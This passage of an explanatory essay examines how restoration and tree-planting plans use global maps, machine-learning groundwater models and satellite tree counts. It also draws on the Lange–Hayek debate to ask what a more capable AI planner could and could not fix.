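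Strassburg and colleagues tested the objection in two ways. First, they used satellite maps with 30-metre pixels instead of 300-metre ones to find natural vegetation that the original map had counted as farmland. When they excluded this vegetation and reran the optimization, the new plan stored 4.6 percent less carbon. Second, they kept the original plan but raised the figure from 6 tonnes to 40 for every selected area where crops and natural vegetation are mixed. This lowered the gain by 8.6 percent, which they say is well within their margin of error.

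The second test is easy to extend, because the loss grows in proportion to the carbon already there. If all the mixed land held as much as Indonesian farmland, the gain would fall by

8.6% × (97 − 6) / (40 − 6) ≈ 23%

That is too pessimistic for most places, so the carbon estimate holds up fairly well. Strassburg and colleagues add that the high Indonesian figure includes oil palm plantations, which few people would want to protect for their wildlife. That is a fair point, and it also shows how little you can learn about a farm from its carbon figure. Anyone living nearby could tell a family's mixed garden from a company's oil palms, even if both hold the same amount of carbon.

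Correcting the plan's carbon figure does not help the farmers of Kerala, because the plan could still require them to leave even if the figure were accurate to within 10 percent.

### Should anyone make global priority maps?

Wyborn and Evans (2021), in *Conservation needs to break free from global priority mapping*, object altogether to mapping conservation priorities for the whole world. They found more than 150 journal articles since 2000 that do this or something close to it. They think scientists keep making such maps partly because prestigious journals publish them and the attention brings in money for the next one. The maps can use only knowledge that can be recorded as a value for every square of a grid. They leave out, for example, a rule about who may cut fodder after a poor monsoon, and research that could have recorded that rule loses funding to more maps.

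Wyborn and Evans also observe that national climate and biodiversity strategies seldom use the maps. This is hard to reconcile with Fleischman's warning about displacement unless others act on the maps, such as investors, charities or politicians looking for a scientific reason to do what they already wanted. The ecologist Matthew Fagan, another critic, expects something like this. He told Mongabay that people are so eager to plant trees that they will act on anything labelled a priority.

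Defenders of global maps accept much of this. Chaplin-Kramer, Brauman and colleagues, including Strassburg, agree in *Conservation needs to integrate knowledge across scales* that effective and fair conservation has to be rooted locally, but they call the choice between global and local knowledge a false dichotomy.

Local people and global datasets provide different information. A farmer in Kerala knows which slope floods, which a global dataset may not record. But the farmer cannot know that a frog on that slope lives almost nowhere else, and the dataset may include the frog's range. The Great Plains Shelterbelt used both kinds of knowledge by setting a rainfall limit and making agreements with farmers.

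Agreeing that both kinds matter doesn't settle who decides when they conflict. A restoration map, even one described as a starting point, doesn't give residents the power to refuse that farmers had on the Great Plains. Wyborn and Evans would rather build the global picture from local studies, and one of their examples is the Global Atlas of Environmental Justice, a database of environmental conflicts compiled from local accounts. A planner could use it to check whether people already dispute a piece of land, but it was not designed to compare how much carbon or how many species different sites would gain.

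### High-tech modernism

Planners could answer some of these complaints with finer categories. The Soviet instructions divided the steppe into 19 types of soil, while a machine-learning system can describe every 30-metre square separately. Henry Farrell, whose essay on Scott asked whether language models would ease or worsen the old problems, examined this change with the sociologist Marion Fourcade in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023). They call the use of machine-learning algorithms to organize social, economic and political life "high-tech modernism".

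A bureaucracy sorts everyone into a few crude categories that it writes down in advance and changes slowly. A machine-learning system learns to sort from examples that people have labelled, or finds clusters in the data by itself. Its categories can be narrow, number in the thousands, and shift as new data arrive. Netflix, for example, places its viewers in more than two thousand groups according to what they watch. This loses much less information, which answers part of Scott's complaint about legibility.

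Scoring people individually can make it harder for them to have a say, as Farrell and Fourcade show with the history of credit in the United States. Until the 1970s, lenders openly used race, sex and marital status to decide who got credit, and refused loans across whole neighbourhoods, most of them Black. This injustice was visible on a map, and people who had been refused knew what they had in common. After the law banned this discrimination, lenders turned to individual scores. Some later systems used signals as weak as the average battery level of a person's phone. Someone with a low score may not know why, or who else has the same problem, so it is hard to organize a protest.

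Farmers could also find it hard to challenge an AI planner's decisions about their land. A farmer who read the Soviet instructions could object that they gave the wrong soil type for a field. CAPTAIN, the reinforcement-learning tool, ranks each cell of a map by passing 16 numbers through a neural network. A farmer whose land ranked near the top would have trouble finding out which number was responsible, and more trouble showing that it was wrong.

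Strassburg's map came from a published formula with a few terms, so Fleischman could zoom in on Kerala and see the problem, and Doelman could find the figure of 6 tonnes and dispute it. Both would have been harder with a less transparent system. But an official's private judgment can be as opaque as a neural network, so replacing that judgment with a published formula could make a plan easier to contest.

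According to Farrell and Fourcade, high-tech systems also correct themselves by adjusting their categories to people's reactions. This works quickly for films, because a viewer who dislikes a suggestion stops watching within minutes. It would work badly for trees. The poplars of Zhangbei did well at first, so a system that learned from early results would have kept recommending them.

### What more data can and cannot fix

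Planners can miss what residents know and want for three different reasons, and collecting data helps with some much more than others.

| Why the plan misses it | Example | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has recorded it | How high in a channel to plant an acacia | Partly |
| Records exist, but the model leaves them out | Carbon in farmers' trees | Yes, if the modellers use them |
| People want different things | Pasture or forest on the same land | It can show the trade-off but not settle it |

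Missing records are the easiest problem to underestimate. A researcher can interview Amadour Isasow about planting acacias in Senegal and write down his answer, but part of his skill is judging a new channel in a new year. Scott would add that a person keeps learning after a rule is written down, so the rule goes out of date.

Records can also leave out communities with less power. *Land tenure regimes influenced long-term restoration gains and reversals across Brazil's Atlantic forest*, a 2025 study, found 95,568 hectares of lasting restoration between 1985 and 2022 on the Indigenous lands and land-reform settlements it examined. Many of these communities had little or no restoration funding, and formal projects had often excluded them. Their trees are visible in satellite images, but a planner who learned what works only from funded projects' records would miss these communities.

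*Promoting equity in the use of algorithms*, a commentary on conservation in the high seas, similarly argues that developers must deal with gaps in uneven data before relying on algorithms. It adds that algorithms' recommendations are not inevitably unfair.

When a model leaves out records that exist, adding them is straightforward. Strassburg and colleagues put better carbon figures into their model after someone objected. The Indian study of 579 districts added poverty and land ownership to restoration maps and reached a different recommendation. Since most districts have mainly private land, it suggests restoring farmland and pasture that people keep using, before carbon projects and forests. It is less clear whether this can work for the whole world. *Fifteen essential science advances needed for effective restoration of the world's forest landscapes* notes that the global priority areas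 had no social, cultural or livelihood objectives, and that nobody is sure how to include them at that scale.

Conflicting wishes are different, because a planner could know everyone's preferences exactly and still not know what to do. Imagine a village with three groups of equal size and three possible plans:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herders | Open pasture | Scattered trees | Plantation |
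| Gum collectors | Scattered trees | Plantation | Open pasture |
| Planting labourers | Plantation | Open pasture | Scattered trees |

Two of the three groups prefer pasture to scattered trees, two prefer scattered trees to a plantation, and two prefer a plantation to pasture. Whichever plan the village picks, a majority would rather have another one. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, and no survey can remove them. The village needs a procedure, such as bargaining, compensation for the losers, or a rule about whose land it is. A designer who builds a program to score each plan has already chosen a procedure, perhaps without noticing.

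### Language models and reporting apps

Language models could help gather unrecorded knowledge, because people can express it in words rather than as numbers on a grid. A herder could tell a chatbot in Pulaar, a language of northern Senegal, what is likely to go wrong at a planned site. The model could then summarize a hundred such conversations for the forestry agency.

The model's own advice may miss what herders know, because it learned mostly from text and herders have written little of it. Farrell and Fourcade write that machine learning can pick up tacit information in ways that are "sometimes spookily right" and sometimes misguided. A forester reading fluent advice about an unfamiliar district would have trouble telling whether it was right.

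To test whether a model's advice is worse in languages with less text, researchers could ask it the same questions about the same sites in French, Wolof and Pulaar. Experienced residents and foresters would grade its answers alongside answers written by local people, without knowing which were which. To test whether local knowledge changes decisions, an agency could collect residents' accounts from every village, give its planners summaries from a random half of the villages, and compare the sites and species they choose in each half. Counting users or conversations would not answer either question.

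No one can know yet whether such advice produces lasting trees, because a bad plantation can look healthy for ten years and people have used language models widely for only about four.

Reporting apps already give communities some control over the data they record. With Mapeo, a mapping app, communities choose their own categories and icons and exchange data directly between devices, without a central server. SIKU, an app from the Arctic Eider Society in Canada, collects local knowledge of sea ice and environmental change. Its users own their data, and even the society has to ask them for access.

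An app of this kind could help fill the gaps in the Great Green Wall's records. Residents could count living seedlings after each dry season and report broken fences the day they fell. But no published evaluation appears to compare tree survival in Great Green Wall communities with and without such an app. Reporting a broken fence would also do little good if nobody paid to repair it, as happened in Senegal.

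If an agency paid for surviving trees, some people would report trees that had died, as Soviet farms had reason to do. Random inspections could prevent most of this. Somebody who cares only about money will report honestly when

q × F > b

where q is the chance of an inspection, b the gain from a false report, and F what the person loses if caught. If a false report earns $100 and getting caught costs $500 in future payments, the agency has to inspect more than one plot in five. That is cheaper than visiting them all, but the inspectors need to be people whose own budgets don't depend on the number of living trees.

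## Can machine learning predict groundwater and detect dying trees?

Inspectors can check whether a sample of reported trees is alive, but they cannot see the aquifer below or visit millions of hectares every year. Machine learning can help with both problems, since some models estimate groundwater from weather and other data and others find individual trees in satellite images. Both kinds of model are most reliable where conditions resemble their training data, and a large planting program changes those conditions.

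### How a groundwater model learns

A physical model calculates where water goes. For one patch of aquifer, in simplified form,

S × Δh = R − A + N

where S is the specific yield, Δh the change in the height of the water table, R the recharge, A the water pumped out and N the net flow from neighbouring patches. The model repeats this for every patch and time step. Modellers have to supply details that few people have measured, such as how easily water moves through each layer of rock. In return, they can test a planting plan by lowering the recharge under the new trees.

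A machine-learning model looks for patterns in past records instead. In *Towards a global spatial machine learning model for seasonal groundwater level predictions*, Kunz, Schulz and colleagues (2025) combined weekly water levels from 5,288 wells in Germany with data on rain, temperature, humidity and leaf area, and with fixed descriptions of each site's rock, soil and land cover. Their neural networks used a year of data to predict water levels for the next 12 weeks. The team trained the networks on about 4.5 million records, adjusting them to reduce the error between predicted and measured levels, then tested them on three later years. In these tests the networks received the actual weather for the 12 weeks, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

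Two machine-learning models of groundwater relied on more wells than most dry regions have. *A Framework for AI-Ready Data in Earth and Environmental Science* (2026) describes the first, a European model trained on a physical simulation instead of measurements. Its developers then gave it observed rain and soil moisture and checked the results at 2,569 wells. The second, for the United States, was trained on average water-table depths in 726,828 grid cells with well data. The study of groundwater across China's Three-North region, by contrast, had 21 wells for checking its satellite estimates. Even the American averages hide any long-term decline, because they combine measurements from 1914 to 2023.

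Satellite gravity data cover places without wells. In *Reconstruction of Global Groundwater Storage Anomaly from GRACE Satellite Gravimetry*, Sarkar, Sarkar and Haydar (2026) subtracted other stores of water from the satellite data, then trained a neural network to split the rest into a trend, a seasonal cycle and a remainder. They combined the two approaches by limiting each place's trend to the moisture that the atmosphere could supply.

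The typical error on data withheld from training was 7 centimetres of water, equal to nearly 13 years of the average decline in the Three-North region. Errors in single months partly cancel over two decades, so the method can detect a long regional decline much better than a sudden local one. It cannot single out one plantation, because a median-sized Great Green Wall plot in Senegal covers less than a thousandth of one cell on the finished map.

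### Accuracy at wells the model has not seen

Most groundwater studies score their models by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − average)²

A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts the well's average level scores 0, and anything worse is negative. The better of Kunz and colleagues' two networks had a median score of 0.5 for the 12-week predictions. It scored above 0.68 at a quarter of the wells and below 0 at 15 percent. All of these wells had supplied training data. Networks that did not receive past water levels did much worse.

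A planner often needs a prediction for a place without a well. Liesch and Ohmer (2026), in *Strategies for incorporating static features into global deep learning models*, tested such predictions using 667 German wells. They trained on nine tenths of the wells, predicted the rest, and repeated this until every well had been left out once. The best median score was 0.81 for later years at wells used in training and 0.74 at wells left out. A model using only weather data scored 0.73 at the wells left out, so descriptions of soil, rock and land use added almost nothing there. Replacing these descriptions with statistics on each well's past water levels raised the score to 0.82, but a planner can calculate those statistics only where there is already a well.

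Results were worse for English wells. In *Exploring the generalisation ability and interpretability of Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) networks*, Fang, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained a network on records from 636 wells up to 2014. An LSTM carries information forward from earlier time steps, which suits slow systems like aquifers. For 2015 to 2019, its predictions scored above 0.5 at about 60 percent of the same wells. At 341 other wells, most scores were negative.

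Predictions with a negative score can still be useful. Suppose a water table varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and a model predicts every rise and fall exactly but puts the water 2 metres too deep. Its score is 1 − 4/1 = −3. Many of the English predictions had this kind of error, and at about 40 percent of the new wells the timing of rises and falls was good. Good timing would help a water company watching for drought, but a forester needs to know the depth, because roots that reach water at one depth may not reach it 2 metres lower.

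Fang and colleagues also replaced the site descriptions with random numbers. The network performed equally well at wells it had trained on, which suggests that it had used the descriptions mainly to tell the wells apart. At new wells, the real descriptions raised the share of wells with well-timed predictions from about 20 to 40 percent. A physical model performed about as well as the network at the 124 new wells where the team could compare them. Much of the difficulty for both kinds of model therefore comes from how little anyone knows about the ground.

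For the same reason, a single accuracy figure, such as the 90 percent reported for the Chinese forage framework, is hard to interpret without knowing how the test sites were chosen.

### Droughts, warmer climates and new land cover

Groundwater models are also less reliable when levels go beyond anything in the record. In *Never Train a Deep Learning Model on a Single Well?*, Ohmer and Liesch (2026) examined levels in 2,951 German wells that fell below the lowest 1 percent or above the highest 1 percent of each well's training data. Neither models trained on one well nor models trained on many could predict these levels reliably. The models trained on many wells tended to overestimate very low levels, which is the more dangerous mistake for a planter.

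Cutting the training set at random from 2,951 wells to 451 made little difference to overall accuracy, while removing the wells that behaved least like the others improved it. A desert county might therefore gain little from a national model trained mostly on wetter farmland. Even the tests on withheld wells don't show how accurate the predictions would be in a county with no records, because they used those wells' past levels to set the scale of the predictions.

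*GroundHog* (2025) reports a similar problem in Bangladesh. Its model turns coarse groundwater estimates into a finer map. When trained on all years but one and tested on that year, the model explained 93 percent of the variation on average, but only 70 percent in 2022, when groundwater changed most.

Some models do better, such as a network in *Pure and physics-guided deep learning approaches for spatio-temporal groundwater level prediction* (2026) whose predictions followed unprecedented drops at wells in north-western Italy in the summers of 2022 and 2023. A second version, which also used information on where recharge occurs, misjudged the size of the drop at one well and predicted recovery too early at another. Adding physical knowledge to a network evidently doesn't always improve its predictions.

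Nie, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking deep learning*, predicted total water storage in 515 river basins and found that linear regression outperformed two kinds of deep network. They fitted a separate regression with a time trend to each basin, which may have helped where people were steadily draining the water. A linear trend would not help predict the effect of a plantation that starts draining an aquifer only in its eleventh year.

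Tests of how these models handle a warmer climate have used rivers rather than aquifers. In *Deep learning hydrologic projections under climate change*, Wi and Steinschneider found that a national neural network for river flow predicted water losses of 25 percent under warming, which they considered unrealistically large. Nobody can check this against measurements yet, so their judgment rests on physical models. This network predicted too little water, while the German ones overestimated very low levels and underestimated very high ones, so planners cannot correct for these errors with a fixed safety margin.

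The closest test of changed land cover also concerns rivers. *Assessing Streamflow Alteration from Land-Use and Land Cover Changes* compared three neural networks trained on data from thousands of American stream gauges. One had no land-cover data, one had a fixed map, and one had a map updated every year. All three predicted river flow well at new places. But when farmers left more or less land fallow, the network with yearly maps reproduced the change in flow much better than the others, and the one with a fixed map did worse than the one with no map. A model can therefore be accurate overall and still fail to predict what happens when people change the land.

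### Why planting undermines the model

A model trained on grassland wells learns how the water table responds to weather under grass, but trees change that response. At the hypothetical site with 450 millimetres of rain, the water table would not drop in the plantation's first ten years, so the model's predictions would stay correct and a decade of new records would make it look more trustworthy. After that, the water table would fall below the predictions, and the gap would eventually grow by 0.2 metres a year.

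The error would hardly show in short forecasts. A 12-week forecast starts from the latest measured level, and the water table would fall by less than 5 centimetres in that time, compared with 3.5 metres over 30 years.

Adding leaf area to the inputs might not solve this. In natural grassland, leaves are usually densest when water is plentiful, so a network could wrongly predict wet ground beneath a dense plantation that uses a lot of water.

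The tests on wells also provide little evidence about plantations because of how the researchers chose the wells. Fang and colleagues started with 2,902 wells and left out about half, those with a long-term trend or a sudden change. Liesch and Ohmer kept only wells whose levels weather could explain, to exclude effects such as pumping. Both choices suited their research questions, but a well under a new plantation is likely to develop the kind of trend they excluded.

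A better test would be to train a model on data from wells in plantations of many ages and in nearby grassland, then use it to predict the water table under whole plantations left out of the training. This would require years of records from places where agencies have rarely drilled wells.

A model that has learned only the effect of weather is useful as a baseline. If the water table falls well below what the weather would explain, something else is taking the water. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, a gap of 0.6 metres would be a reasonable trigger for an investigation. At the hypothetical site, that gap would appear after about fifteen and a half years, which is late but still before most of the 30-year decline. A second well in unplanted land nearby would help show whether trees or pumps were responsible. A simple stream gauge might give a warning sooner,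 because the streams in the example shrink throughout the first ten years.

### How many trees can the soil supply?

Planters could avoid some of these problems by planting fewer trees from the start. In *Simulation of suitable habitats of typical plants*, Lü, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined two maps of a sandy region of 460,000 square kilometres in northern China to work out how densely to plant saxaul (a desert shrub) and Mongolian pine.

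The first map shows where each species could live. A program called MaxEnt compared the climate, soil and terrain at 25 recorded locations per species with conditions across the region. The second map shows how many plants the soil could supply:

capacity = V × (θ − θ₀) / W

Here V is the volume of the top metre of soil, θ the share of it that is water, θ₀ the share at which plants wilt, and W the water that a mature plant uses. Using both maps can prevent planting too densely where the climate is suitable but the soil is dry. The climate of the Horqin Sandy Land suits pine very well, but its sand holds little water, so Lü and colleagues recommend spacing pines there at 10.5 by 15 metres, compared with 6.5 by 9.5 metres on better steppe.

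Their recommendation for saxaul is much less convincing. A spacing of 1.5 by 2 metres gives about 333,000 plants per square kilometre, more than three times the density of 80,000 to 100,000 that it is supposed to match. At the stated 4.43 cubic metres of water per plant, these shrubs would need

333,000 × 4.43 ≈ 1.48 million cubic metres

of water, but the top metre of soil under a square kilometre has a total volume of only 1 million cubic metres. The English version is a machine translation, which may have garbled a unit. The best capacity for pine also appears as 140,000 trees per square kilometre in one place and 14,000 in another, and only the lower figure is close to the recommended spacing. A forester should not use these densities without checking the original data.

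The formula also leaves out how often rain replaces the water in the soil. It only divides that water by the amount a plant uses. Trees can use stored water only once if rain does not replace it. Lü and colleagues think their estimate for saxaul may be slightly too low because it excludes water below the first metre. But deep water is also easy to exhaust, and in Zhangbei the dry layer beneath the dead poplars had not recovered.

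*The carrying capacity for vegetation of forest land across China* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used satellite measurements of leaf area, together with climate and soil data, to estimate how much vegetation China's forest land could sustain from 2001 to 2020 and to forecast it to 2030. Existing vegetation already exceeded the estimated capacity near the boundary between the country's dry and wet climates, while forests in the Greater Khingan Mountains in the northeast could support more.

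An agency could use such a map to decide where to look for trouble first. The map could also overestimate how much forest the land can support if some of today's forests are living on stored water.

Neither team reports checking its limits against later tree survival. Lü and colleagues compared their limits with habitats and densities from other studies, and Yu and colleagues' abstract mentions no check of this kind. A survival check would be simple to design. Researchers could calculate the capacity of each 1980s plantation site using only data from before planting, then see whether more trees died where planters had exceeded it.

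### Counting trees from space

To count trees automatically, researchers mark the crowns in a sample of satellite images and use them to train a deep network to recognise crowns by their colour, shape and texture. The network then outlines each crown in new images, and a program counts the outlines. *Tree level change detection over Ahmedabad city* (2024) applied this method to an Indian city, using images from 2011 and 2018 in which each pixel covers a half-metre square of ground.

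In Senegal, Fassinou and colleagues used a map of individual trees to compare plantations with the surrounding land. The Great Green Wall plots gained an average of 5.7 trees and 72 square metres of crown per hectare. The added crown covers only 0.7 percent of the ground, too little to change greenness much. The private plantations gained 619 square metres of crown per hectare. Above-ground biomass rose by 0.46 tonnes per hectare on the Wall's plots and 3.36 tonnes on the private ones.

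Fassinou and colleagues consider these figures a success because each extra tree on the Wall's plots added about 18 square metres of crown, compared with 9 on the private plots. They suggest judging projects by the quality of their trees rather than the number. Trees with more space do often grow wider crowns. But a fence also protects trees that were there before the planting. If those trees grew, dividing all the new crown area by the number of extra trees would overstate how much crown each planted tree added.

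This early result compared different pieces of land rather than the same land at two dates, so it cannot show whether missing trees died or never took root. Methods have since developed. *Counting Trees from Satellite Imagery with Noisy Supervision* (2026) covers training on imperfect labels and draws on crowd-counting methods. It also cites a national map of tree species in Germany and a method for mapping individual trees over large areas. Species maps would be especially useful in northern China, where they could show how much of a shelterbelt is still poplar.

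Fassinou and colleagues' abstract gives neither an error rate nor a smallest detectable tree, but the size of a pixel sets a rough limit:

| Width of crown | Area of crown | Half-metre pixels covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.07 m² | 0.3 |
| 1 m | 0.8 m² | 3 |
| 2 m | 3.1 m² | 13 |
| 5 m | 20 m² | 79 |

A seedling with a crown 30 centimetres wide fills less than a third of one pixel, so a network can hardly distinguish it from grass or a stone. A crown 2 metres wide covers enough pixels to show a shape, but many planted trees die long before they reach that size.

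Even a small error rate causes trouble when researchers try to follow individual trees. If a network finds a share d of living trees, independently at each date, and a share m of them die between the two dates, the apparent death rate is

1 − d(1 − m)

If d is 90 percent, 10 percent of the trees appear dead even when all of them are alive. If 5 percent have actually died, 14.5 percent appear dead.

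Comparing total counts avoids most of this error, because the network misses about the same share of trees both times. But if poorer images lower the detection rate d from 90 to 80 percent, the total falls by 11 percent even if no trees die. To measure how many trees the network misses, someone has to count them on the ground in a random sample of plots at each date. Totals can also hide deaths if wild trees grow up in the meantime.

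### From a warning to a repair

Satellite images are least useful in the first years after planting and become more useful after three to five years, when official inspections usually stop. An agency could send people to count seedlings at first, then use yearly images for decades at little extra cost. In Zhangbei, images could have shown poplar crowns thinning before the trees died, but probably not the slower growth that began in the 1980s.

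Warnings also need checking. Suppose 50 of 1,000 stands are failing, and a program detects 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 10 percent of the healthy ones. It would issue 140 warnings, of which 45 would be correct. Visiting 140 stands is far cheaper than visiting 1,000, but an agency that felled every flagged stand without visiting it first would destroy 95 healthy ones.

Some failures were visible without this technology, such as the broken fences in Senegal and the dying poplars in Hebei. A faster warning would have changed little in either place unless someone had the money and permission to act.

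Water shortages are even harder to act on, because the best response may be to remove living trees. Lü and colleagues recommend thinning stands that exceed their water limit, but an official judged by the number of trees has good reason to ignore that advice, at least until trees start dying and the count falls anyway. Agencies could remove this conflict by agreeing before planting that a stand thinned to save water still counts in full towards the target.

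## Would a far more capable AI planner avoid these failures?

Many weaknesses of today's planning tools may disappear as AI improves. A far more capable planner could notice that its objective function leaves out beetles, ask for missing well records and explain to an official why a stand needs thinning, but it could not make an oak grow faster. Economists have argued since the 1920s about what a central planner could achieve with enough computing power, and their debate helps show which failures greater intelligence would prevent.

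### Lange and Hayek

In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a socialist government could find the right prices by trial and error. It would raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus until supply matched demand. He was answering Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins, who thought nobody could in practice solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that describe an economy. By 1967 Lange thought even trial and error was unnecessary, because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

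Lange conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer. He also saw that investment changes the data planners start from, since people did not want television sets until there was a television industry. He took this as a reason to plan long-term investments rather than leave them to markets, whose prices reflect only present conditions. Planners would maximize an objective function within constraints and use the resulting shadow prices, which measure how much the objective would rise if planners loosened a constraint by one unit.

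The example of two tree species shows how this works. Replacing a hectare of species B with species A stores 2 more tonnes of carbon and uses 150 more millimetres of water. If planters must cover all the land and water is scarce, the shadow price of water is

(5 − 3) / (500 − 350) ≈ 0.013 tonnes of carbon per millimetre

At $50 per tonne of carbon, a millimetre of water on one hectare is worth about 67 cents to the plan. A village that could earn more than that by using the water on its crops should keep it. This figure is useful because groundwater rarely has a market price, but it depends on the carbon and water estimates being right.

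*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) had objected that such calculations start by assuming one mind knows everybody's wants and resources. With that information, the remaining problem would be one of logic, but the information exists only in scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces. Hayek accepted that a group of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing that a certain machine is standing idle. Others can use this knowledge only if they leave the decision to the person who has it or get that person's active cooperation. Statistics are a poor substitute because they lump together things that differ in location and quality.

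Hayek therefore wanted the "man on the spot" to decide, using prices to learn what he needs to know about conditions elsewhere. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without having to know why it is scarce.

For tree planting, this argument is strongest for grazing, fences and labour, which change from week to week, and weaker for aquifers. A farmer cannot see how fast the water table is falling under the whole district and, without a price for groundwater, gets no signal to save it. A central planner could measure the aquifer and set each village a water quota, while the villagers choose the trees. This would use Lange's method to supply information that Hayek's "man on the spot" lacks.

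### The same argument about AI

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens the case for local control in two ways. It can turn unwritten local knowledge into data that a headquarters can store, and it lets the headquarters process far more data at once. In their model a headquarters deals with N local managers but can coordinate only K of them. Central control produces more whenever

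λ > (N / K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

Here λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies what a manager's extra effort produces, and α is the share of that effort's value that the manager could get without the headquarters. Suppose a forestry agency has 100 districts and α is 0.2. If the agency can coordinate only 20 districts, central control is sure to do better only when coordination makes effort more than six times as productive. If AI lets the agency coordinate all 100, coordination only has to make effort about 20 percent more productive.

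This result assumes that AI has already captured the local knowledge. If the knowledge stays with the managers, local ownership does better in the same model, because managers who own their shops gain more from learning what the neighbourhood wants. The farmers of Niger and the Great Plains similarly had a stake in the trees they looked after.

Some of the most striking evidence for the model comes from shops. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. The company could see the same day whether the cookies had sold. A forestry agency may wait decades to learn whether a planting worked, so success in retailing is weak evidence that central control would work for trees. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves expect people to keep an advantage, at least for a time, in rare situations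 with little data, and expect local decisions to work better in turbulent periods.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* defends Hayek, arguing that collecting knowledge is only part of the problem because some of it does not exist until people act. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but the company launched the Walkman in 1979, and people discovered they wanted one. Any dataset also reflects somebody's earlier decision about what to record.

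The essay's examples of knowledge that people cannot put into words are less secure. One is a farmer's knowledge that a corner of a field drains badly, which a moisture sensor could also detect. The essay acknowledges that the philosopher Michael Polanyi thought no schooling in theory could replace a driver's skill, and that self-driving cars now perform well. It responds that driving is mostly physical, while judging a borrower depends on social meaning. By that distinction, AI should be good at assessing soil but bad at predicting how people will behave. For example, it would have difficulty predicting whether herders will respect a new fence, partly because the herders may not have decided yet.

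Writers without a free-market agenda also disagree about how much AI changes. The economist Acemoglu (2023) suggests that AI may have fundamentally changed the situation, even if Hayek was right that decentralization is desirable. According to an IMF article (2025), Soviet planners could manage standardized operations but faltered when technology was uncertain. By that reasoning, a central agency should be better at raising a million seedlings than at finding out which suit a new site.

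The AI company Thinking Machines sides with Hayek in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, which argues that deciding what AI should do requires knowledge that people gain through continuous contact with their work. The blogger DBx (2026) quotes the company as blaming the failure of central planning on "the nature of productive knowledge" rather than a lack of intelligence. The company has a commercial interest in this view because it wants to build AI that is as diverse and distributed as its users.

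Most of this debate is about whole economies. Planning a plantation is a much narrower problem, because deciding whether a valley can support poplars doesn't require predicting new consumer products. The planner still faces limits on computation, measurement, time and agreement, and greater intelligence helps much more with some of these than with others.

### Computation and measurement

The hypothetical site gets 450 millimetres of rain a year. Grass there uses 410 millimetres, and a mature plantation would use 470. A planner has to decide whether to plant trees that should live for 30 years.

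Computation is hardly an obstacle. Ordinary software can already choose among millions of sites, and a more capable planner could also work out the planting order, species mix and thinning dates. Its greatest contribution might be to correct how the problem is defined before solving it. After reading about Zhangbei, for example, it could add pests and tree age to a program that had considered only carbon and water. But because of the optimizer's curse, even a perfect search tends to pick sites whose estimated value is too high.

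Better estimates need measurements, and a capable planner can learn more from each one. Suppose foresters measure yearly water use on n plots of mature trees. The standard error of the average is

σ × √[(1 − R²) / n]

where σ is the standard deviation between plots and R² is the share of that variation that the planner can explain from soil, slope and satellite images. If σ is 40 millimetres and the planner explains nothing, 16 plots give a standard error of 10 millimetres, which makes a deficit of 20 hard to distinguish from chance. A planner who explained three quarters of the variation would cut the standard error to 5 millimetres. With cruder methods, the foresters would have needed 64 plots to do as well.

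No analysis can recover what the instruments failed to record. If all 16 instruments read 15 millimetres too low, their average will also be 15 millimetres too low, however cleverly the planner processes the readings. The planner could recommend a different kind of instrument or choose the few new wells that would be most informative, but somebody would still have to pay for the drilling and get the landowner's permission.

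A language model could interview every herder in a district, but herders who expect to lose pasture have little reason to reveal where their animals go in a drought. Using their knowledge requires what Hayek called active cooperation, which an agency has to earn by how it treats people.

### Waiting for the roots

At the example site the water table begins to fall after the tenth year. The fall over the next five years, in metres, is

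0.02 × (t − 10)²

where t is the age of the plantation. After that it falls by 0.2 metres a year. An alarm set at 0.6 metres, twice the typical error of the groundwater model, goes off after about fifteen and a half years. If a more capable planner halved both figures, the alarm would go off after almost fourteen. Even a perfect model could give no warning in the first ten.

Measuring the trees' water use directly would give an earlier clue. In the fifth year, the planner would see that they used 430 millimetres and that the figure was rising. But it might level off at 440, which the rain can supply, or at 470, which is too much. That depends on how far the roots spread, how large the crowns grow, and whether the roots reach the water table.

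The best shortcut is to study trees planted long ago. The Three-North program has left stands of many ages, so a planner could compare 5-, 15- and 30-year-old poplars on similar soil without waiting for any to grow. One study in Zhangbei used tree rings to trace decades of growth and water stress. A capable planner could combine thousands of such records much better than any research team has so far.

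But old stands are an imperfect guide. They include only the trees that survived, which grew up in a different climate from the one new seedlings will face. Anything new, such as a hybrid released last year, has no 30-year-old stands to study, so a planner has to wait for results. Since 1978 there has been time for only one complete 30-year trial and part of another.

### When people want different things

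A more capable planner could find plans that leave everybody better off, such as moving a belt of trees a few hundred metres so that cattle can still reach a well. Some apparent conflicts of values may only result from poor plans. Once no such improvements remain, any further gain for one group is a loss for another. For example, the extra 20 millimetres of water that the trees take from the aquifer each year cannot also refill the wells.

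Intelligence does not determine whose loss matters more. The plan also changes what people want, as Lange's television industry did. By the sixteenth year, guards and gum collectors may depend on the trees and oppose thinning them, although nobody had that interest when the planting began. A planner might predict this, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give those future workers' interests relative to those of today's herders.

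### What current AI agents do

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, give some evidence of how an AI planner might behave. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their research group's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they expect of people, and the leading models scored 65 percent on average.

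A few weeks later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the group's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

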